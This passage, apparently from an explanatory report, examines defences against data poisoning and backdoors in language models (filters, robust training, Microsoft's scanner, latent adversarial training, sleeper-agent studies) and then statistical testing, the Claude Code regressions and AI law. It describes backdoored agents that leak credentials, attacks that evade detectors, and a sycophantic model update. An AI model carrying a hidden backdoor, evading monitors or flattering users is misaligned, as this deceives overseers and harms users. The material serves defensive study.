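Tran and colleagues' poisoned images had the wrong labels, which helped them stand out. An attacker can instead use correctly labelled images that the network represents much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on such images, with 100 poisoned images in a class of about 800. The filter was applied only to the poisoned class and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found no poison. Choosing 135 images at random would have found at least 15 poisoned ones on average. Because there is no gap between the poisoned and clean groups, the direction of greatest variation reflects ordinary differences among the images.

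Text filters have a similar weakness. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison made fine-tuned models more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. The team tried three outlier detectors on the questions, the answers, and both together, and asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. Five of these ten settings found no poison. (The paper's text says that most found none, but its table shows five.)

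The best setting found 39% of the poison, and 63% of the examples it flagged were honest. Another found 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. That is about the same as the poison's share of the data, so this setting did no better than chance. The poison was hard to find because it consisted of ordinary mathematics questions and answers. This was one attack on one dataset, but companies that fine-tune on conversations with their users could realistically face a similar problem.

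A more successful filter looks for patterns that examples share. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, reason that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Poisoned examples may therefore repeat a phrase, or pair similar captions with very different pictures. TraceGuard uses existing image and text models to measure six such relationships in collections of images with text. It removes examples that rank high on several of these measures, and the number removed depends on the data.

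Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of the other filters removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data.

TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in one attack, but the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. The filter also missed the poison in another attack at all four poisoning rates the team tried below 5%, the rates that matter most for web data. On collections with no poison, it discarded 5–10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. A developer with plenty of data could accept that loss, but the filter might remove much of what a model can learn about an unusual subject.

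### Robust estimation

Developers can also use training methods that limit the influence of any poison the filters miss. The simplest example is to use the median instead of the mean. Suppose that honest values follow a normal distribution centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the data is poison. The attacker moves the median most by putting all the poison on one side. If that is the high side, the median moves to about 0.013, the point with 50.5% (0.5/0.99) of the honest values below it. It stays there whether the poison is at 10 or at a billion, while the mean would move by 0.1 in the first case and by 10 million in the second.

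This protection reduces precision somewhat. With clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more samples than the mean to be equally accurate. The protection also weakens as the number of quantities grows, because small shifts add up. A shift of 0.013 in each of a million quantities amounts to a total distance of about 13.

Minimising the average absolute error instead of the squared error can make a fitted line more robust in the same way. In the earlier example of ten points on the curve y = x², the attacker changed the value at x = 5 from 25 to 0.

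| Fitting method | Average squared error in use, clean data | Average squared error in use, one poisoned point |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 8.95 | about 56 |
| Least absolute error | 10.2 | 28.2 |

The robust line is slightly worse on clean data but half as bad after the attack. It would stay at y = 4x − 3 even if the attacker entered minus a million instead of 0. But an attacker who can also choose x can move the line by adding a point far to the right.

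These methods work best against general degradation, where the poison has to have a large effect on the whole model. A backdoor doesn't need such a broad effect because it changes the model's behavior only on inputs that contain the trigger. Tran and colleagues found that robust training techniques designed for general degradation couldn't reliably identify backdoor examples. In language models, limiting the influence of unusual examples also limits what the model learns from legitimate text about rare facts, many of which appear only once.

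### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many groups, based only on the example itself. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote.

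Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 for an answer. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. After 54 changes the result is 126 to 124, so 54 added examples can't change the answer, whatever they contain. A 55th could produce a tie. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the guarantee covers only 27, because an altered example may move to a different group and affect two models.

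The strength of the guarantee depends on how well each model performs when trained on a small share of the data. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, they could guarantee the same share against nine added examples.

Large language models need too much data and computing for a defense that splits the training data among many models and has them vote. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among 250 models would give each about 24 billion. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is less than one token per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or more. A company would also have to run all 250 models to answer each question, and it would need a way to count votes when many of them gave the same correct answer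 in different words.

Even then, a margin of 180 to 70 wouldn't guarantee safety against 250 poisoned documents. The guarantee is conservative, though, because it assumes that one poisoned example can control a model's vote. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poison used in fine-tuning. When given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, a model often produces text that resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner prompts the model this way with 510 different sampling settings. When the team tried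 it on 12 backdoored versions of one small model, the training examples that the output closely matched most often all contained the trigger.

The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger has three effects it can measure:

- It changes the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token affects the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens affect one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little from them.
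- It makes the output more predictable.
- It makes the model's usual answer much less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked strings causes a large change in behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses.

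The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small test. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising none. False alarms matter because backdoors are probably rare. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner had this detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 96% of the models it flagged would be clean. A different scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), wrongly flagged clean models in its first test, which used three backdoored models and five clean ones.

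Microsoft's tests also favoured its scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which made the models likely to memorise them. The team didn't test backdoors planted by a few hundred documents in pretraining, which may leave a much fainter trace. The search doesn't require knowing the backdoor's purpose, but the final step measured only repeated answers and insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model give bad medical advice would probably require another measure.

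Microsoft lists further limits. Customers can't use the scanner on a model they can reach only through a company's service. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer added to identify its own model, and the team hasn't tried it on models that process images. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

### Triggers without a fixed string

The scanner works mainly on triggers that are fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a subject, a situation or an event. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger, and other research in which the trigger was spread over several parts of a conversation.

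Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a subject. They propose comparing the suspect model with a public one they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

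The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference for eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.74 with one measure of difference, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. An investigator could therefore learn roughly what sets off the backdoor by reading the top of the list. But the result depends on having prompts close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few such groups themselves because they expected any large collection to include them.

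Finding a backdoor's trigger can be difficult even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work backwards from the harmful action to the trigger in simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data removed some of the backdoors in the pretraining experiments but not others. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia by training the model to do the opposite, which they could do because they knew what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can only train the model on general good behaviour.

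In 2024, Anthropic tried to train backdoors out of "sleeper agents", models in which it had deliberately planted them. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, neither fine-tuning on good answers nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. A backdoor that no longer appears in tests may therefore still be there, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check.

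Targeted latent adversarial training is more promising. The developer chooses a kind of bad behaviour, disturbs the model's internal activity in whatever way most encourages it, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The disturbance replaces the unknown trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method removed triggered behaviour more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The developer still has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

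Investigators may also be able to turn off a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Disabling some internal components suppressed the switch. But components that detected the trigger almost perfectly didn't necessarily control what the model did next, so an investigator can't assume that disabling the best detectors will disable the backdoor. Finding these components also required having the trigger.

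### Tracing an answer to its training data

Once someone has noticed a bad answer, an investigator can try to work out which training examples caused it. For a line fitted by least squares, each example's effect can be calculated exactly. In the ten-point example, changing the value at x = 5 from 25 to 0 lowers the prediction at x = 6 by about 11.4, and an investigator who removes each point in turn and refits the line will soon find the altered one.

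Retraining a neural network once for each example left out would take far too long. *Influence functions* instead use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. The estimates are approximate and can miss poison that works as a group. If 250 documents jointly planted a backdoor, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test examples. An investigator therefore needs to start from an output produced by the backdoor's trigger.

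A false claim is easier to trace, because its wording may appear in the training data. Anyone can search the public data behind Olmo 3 for the text of a suspicious answer. A match shows where the model could have learned the claim, but doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test of a defence is less informative if the attacker did not try to evade it. The bounds for the median and for partition-and-vote training hold against any attacker, even one who knows the method, as long as the amount of poison stays within the limit. The other defences depend on patterns that an attacker may be able to avoid.

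Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against attackers with full knowledge of it. In one attack, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poison TraceGuard removed to 12.67%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another, changing both the images and the text let 99% of the poison through, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 87.40% to 8.07%. This partly supports the idea that poison has to leave a shared pattern to be effective, but the first result shows that an attacker can still gain something by hiding that pattern. Li and colleagues also cite attacks that make the representations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones, which defeats filters such as spectral signatures.

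Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by training the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the public model's. They couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one evasion strategy, and other researchers might find a better one.

Microsoft's scanner has no such test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, so the scanner would no longer benefit from partial matches. In Furukawa and Oprea's test, most of the poison got through the filters even though the attacker hadn't designed it to avoid those particular ones.

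### Restricting what a model can do

Since no scanner can rule out a backdoor, companies also need to limit the damage one could do. If the computer running Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent could connect only to a short list of approved addresses, the model would still produce its command to download the attacker's program, but the download would fail. This restriction works even if nobody knows the trigger or suspects a backdoor.

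*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until its instructions contain a certain date, and then makes an extra call to an outside tool that sends login credentials to an attacker. The proposed defences check the tool calls themselves, so they don't depend on recognising the date. A company could go further by never giving one agent both access to credentials and permission to send data outside the company, and by requiring a person to approve payments or deletions.

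A monitor can also watch the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. It warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the classifier.

Restricting a model's permissions does little when the harm is in its answers. A coding agent has to be allowed to write code, so reviewers or tests have to catch any subtle flaws in what it writes. A medical chatbot with no tools can still recommend the wrong dose.

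## Catching statistical errors before and after release

Developers can measure how often ordinary statistical errors occur by testing a system before release and monitoring it in use afterwards. They cannot eliminate all of these errors, and there is no poisoned file to remove.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 0.3% and n = 1,000. A rate much above 0.3% is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but the tests don't rule out a rate just below 0.3%, which would produce nearly 30,000 failures over ten million uses. In general, after n tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a developer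 needs about three million tests without a failure.

This limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 tests are really 50 questions in 20 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, for which the limit is about 6%. If the developer fixes a failure and repeats the same 1,000 tests, passing them all is weaker evidence than passing 1,000 new ones.

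The limit is also much looser for small groups of users. If only 20 of the 1,000 tests are in Arabic, the failure rate in Arabic could still be as high as 14% even if the system passes all of them. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. To be 95% sure that the limits for 20 groups all hold, the developer can use 99.75% confidence for each, which raises the limit from about 3/n to 6/n.

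Outside testers can find errors that a developer misses because its test data has the same errors as its training data, as the University of Michigan did with the first Epic sepsis model. A hospital's own test can be fairly small and still reveal a large shortfall, provided the hospital's labels are sound. If a model catches 60% of cases, a test on 100 of the hospital's past cases will estimate that rate with a standard error of about five percentage points.

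### Measuring calibration

A system that signals when it is unsure lets people check the doubtful answers. The signal is useful only if the stated confidence means something. To measure this, a tester groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The *calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

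Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.5 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 1% chance of fraud has no calibration error, but an official can't use it to decide which claims to check. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a group, so a model that is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults may look well calibrated overall.

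### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

1. The developer holds out n cases that the model did not train on. Let n be 99.
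2. For each case, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up if necessary. Here that is the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, the system returns every answer with a score of at most 0.85, meaning every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

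If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 30% of bronchitis and 10% of heart failure, the system returns pneumonia and bronchitis. The doctor can tell from a long list that the model can't narrow the diagnosis down.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 held-out ones, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the true diagnosis is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. This argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee also holds for a bad model, but its sets have to be larger.

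The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose that 90% of patients are adults and the rest are children, and that the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of adults but only 45% of children. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. The developer can provide a separate 90% guarantee for children by computing a threshold just for them, which takes at least nine held-out children, and many more for the threshold to be stable. The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples. With only 99 held-out cases, a particular hospital's success rate will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

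The guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. If the same hospital becomes a children's centre and half of its patients are now children, the sets contain the right diagnosis only 70% of the time, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. If the labels are wrong, the set covers the diagnosis that the hospital would record, whether or not it is true. The basic method also needs a list of possible answers, which a chatbot writing free text doesn't have.

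### Abstention and human review

Systems commonly decide the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on the 80% of cases where it is most confident and 62% of the time on the rest, or 90% overall. If reviewers get 85% of the cases they receive right, overall accuracy rises to 94.6%. The remaining 5.4% of cases are errors, and almost half of these (2.4% of all cases) are confident mistakes that no reviewer saw. To find such mistakes, the company also has to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases.

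Reviewers who see the model's answer first may also go along with it. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. In practice, doctors' decisions about whom to enrol likewise did little to correct the bias of the health-care software that predicted spending instead of illness.

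The design of the review therefore matters at least as much as having one. A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the model's answer provides an independent check, but this takes more time per case. The company can also include cases whose answers it already knows, without telling the reviewers, and count how many errors they catch. Without such a count, it can't tell whether the 85% in the example above is realistic.

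### Watching for drift

*Drift* is a distribution shift that happens while a system is in use. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes several causes. One data supplier may switch from miles to kilometres, a type of malware may appear that was not in a virus scanner's training data, or a merger may change how employees use files, so that normal behaviour looks like an attack.

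To detect drift, a monitor compares current inputs and outputs with those from the period when the developer tested the model. If a model normally flags 5% of claims, it should flag about 500 in a week with 10,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 22. A week with 600 flags would be very unlikely by chance and should trigger an alarm. The alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen, because the model may be responding correctly to an increase in fraud. If honest people start to behave the way fraudsters used to, for instance because a new form confuses them, accuracy can fall even though no single input looks unusual. Developers need correct labels to tell whether accuracy has fallen, and these may arrive months later, after investigations or appeals.

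The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes more likely indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely indicate an attack. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to investigate first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. The guidance's example of a switch from miles to kilometres would take effect overnight, and COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. An attacker can also work slowly, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no change to detect.

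### Trial releases and reference versions

A company can limit the effect of a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. The trial has to be large enough to distinguish a small decline in quality from chance. If an update raises the share of failed answers from 2% to 2.5%, the rise would be hard to see in 1,000 requests but clear in 10,000. The trial also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good because users liked the flattery.

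Comparing two model versions' answers to the same questions is much more sensitive than comparing their average scores. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 885. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would be close to the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose they answered the same questions, and the new version got 20 wrong that the old one got right, but only five right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no real difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

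When a new version is only meant to do the same calculation faster, engineers can use the slower version as a *reference implementation* and investigate any difference too large to come from rounding. They have to run both versions under real operating conditions to catch faults like Anthropic's 2025 top-k bug.

A company that has kept the previous version can then restore it, which is called a *rollback*. This protects later users but doesn't correct medical records or benefit decisions that the faulty version has already affected. To correct those, the company needs a log of which version handled each case.

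### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, three changes that testing had missed affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that all three were in the software around the models, and that direct access to the models was unaffected.

| Change | Dates | What users noticed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
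| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt told the model to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default, so the change affected them even though they could have reversed it.

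The second was a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it did so at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it, who needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it involves only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

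The third change, a limit on the length of the model's messages, caused no decline in the chosen evaluations during several weeks of internal testing. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic restored the old prompt. Running more evaluations also makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran or how large this one was. Still, removing the instruction had little downside, so engineers didn't need strong proof that it was harmful.

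Users noticed the overall decline before Anthropic's tests could reproduce it. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, six weeks before the prompt change, so these reports can't have been about that change. At first, engineers found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and the decline looked broad and inconsistent because the changes affected different users at different times. Specific examples that other people could reproduce helped most.

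Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It will also release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, with *soak periods* in which a change runs for a while before the company extends it. More staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. These measures address the causes well, but a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour could still go undetected in a short trial if few people leave a session open.

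### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on statistical error, but the main ones do not apply yet. They cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide on benefits. Article 10 requires the data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also consider the local setting where the system will be used, look for gaps in the data, and examine their assumptions about what the data measure. That last duty would have been relevant to the software that used spending to measure illness.

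The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. It also requires measures against feedback loops and, where appropriate, data poisoning. The article sets no minimum accuracy and leaves measurement methods to later work. A single accuracy figure could be badly misleading. If 500 of 10,000 patients have skin cancer, a system that misses all 500 and flags 100 healthy people is still 94% accurate.

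Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring model in November 2027 and avoid both articles as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives developers a reason to avoid major improvements, contrary to the law's purpose.

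The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Developers of the most capable ones already have duties under the Act, including testing and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both these duties and Article 15.

American federal guidance is voluntary. The NIST terminology by Vassilev and colleagues, whose latest edition is from 2025, has no legal force and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on data security on May 22, 2025, and encourages organisations to review it. Much of the guidance's advice is sound, including tracking where data came from, checking hashes and demanding assurances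 from anyone who supplies a model. But it also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found a few months later that this does little against a backdoor.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes incident reporting compulsory. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

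These laws leave out most of the harm that statistical errors cause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's approach with the usual state laws on bias and discrimination. A fraud model that falsely accuses thousands of people would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. Such models are also usually far too small for California's law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California legislature accepts in the law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

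People harmed by an error may also learn little from the reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to the statute's text at CounselStack. New York will let members of the public report incidents, but IRMI notes that the law gives them no right to sue.

### Who answers for an inevitable error

Developers can truthfully say that every statistical system makes mistakes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that saying so lets them avoid responsibility for particular mistakes. The paper builds on a 1996 warning by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, that programmers excused faults by calling bugs inevitable.

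Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses somebody's cancer, the developer can say the system is performing as promised, since it was expected to be wrong about 6% of the time. If accuracy later falls, the developer can call that a bug. They point out that a developer can switch between these two excuses, so that nobody has to answer for any error. The developer can also blame chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can change which tumours it misses.

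The reply that zero error is impossible is true but incomplete. If two moles look identical in a photograph and only one is cancerous, no program that uses only the photograph can classify both correctly. Cooper and colleagues accept that no model is perfect and note that experts usually suspect overfitting when a model scores 100%.

But the reply doesn't show that 6% is the lowest achievable rate. Part of the 6% may come from the developer's choices, such as using too simple a model, including too few pictures of dark skin, or stopping the search early. Even when the total can't be reduced, somebody decides how to divide it between missed cancers and false alarms, whether to tell patients about it, and whether to get a second opinion on doubtful cases. So the impossibility of zero error excuses only the errors that remain after reasonable effort, and the developer should have to show that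 it made that effort. Cooper and colleagues give a precedent in unfair discrimination by algorithms, which many researchers treated as a problem to solve rather than an inevitable result of biased data.

When many people contributed to a system, finding the one at fault may be impossible. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest *strict liability* for a range of harms. Whoever is best placed to prevent an error would have to compensate the victim, even if nobody did anything wrong. This would give developers a reason to reduce errors that no regulator has thought to test for, and victims would no longer bear the whole loss themselves.

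Strict liability could also discourage systems that are safer than people. Suppose doctors miss 100 cancers a year, ten of them through negligence, and a system would miss only 50. If doctors pay only for negligence and the system's developer pays for every miss, the developer pays five times as much for causing half the harm. Applying the same rule to hospitals whether they use doctors or software would remove that distortion but require a much larger change to medical law.

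Victims would still have to prove that the error caused their loss. This is feasible for a misread scan or a false benefit debt because records connect the harm to a particular decision. But someone who followed a wrong search summary months ago may have no record of what it said.
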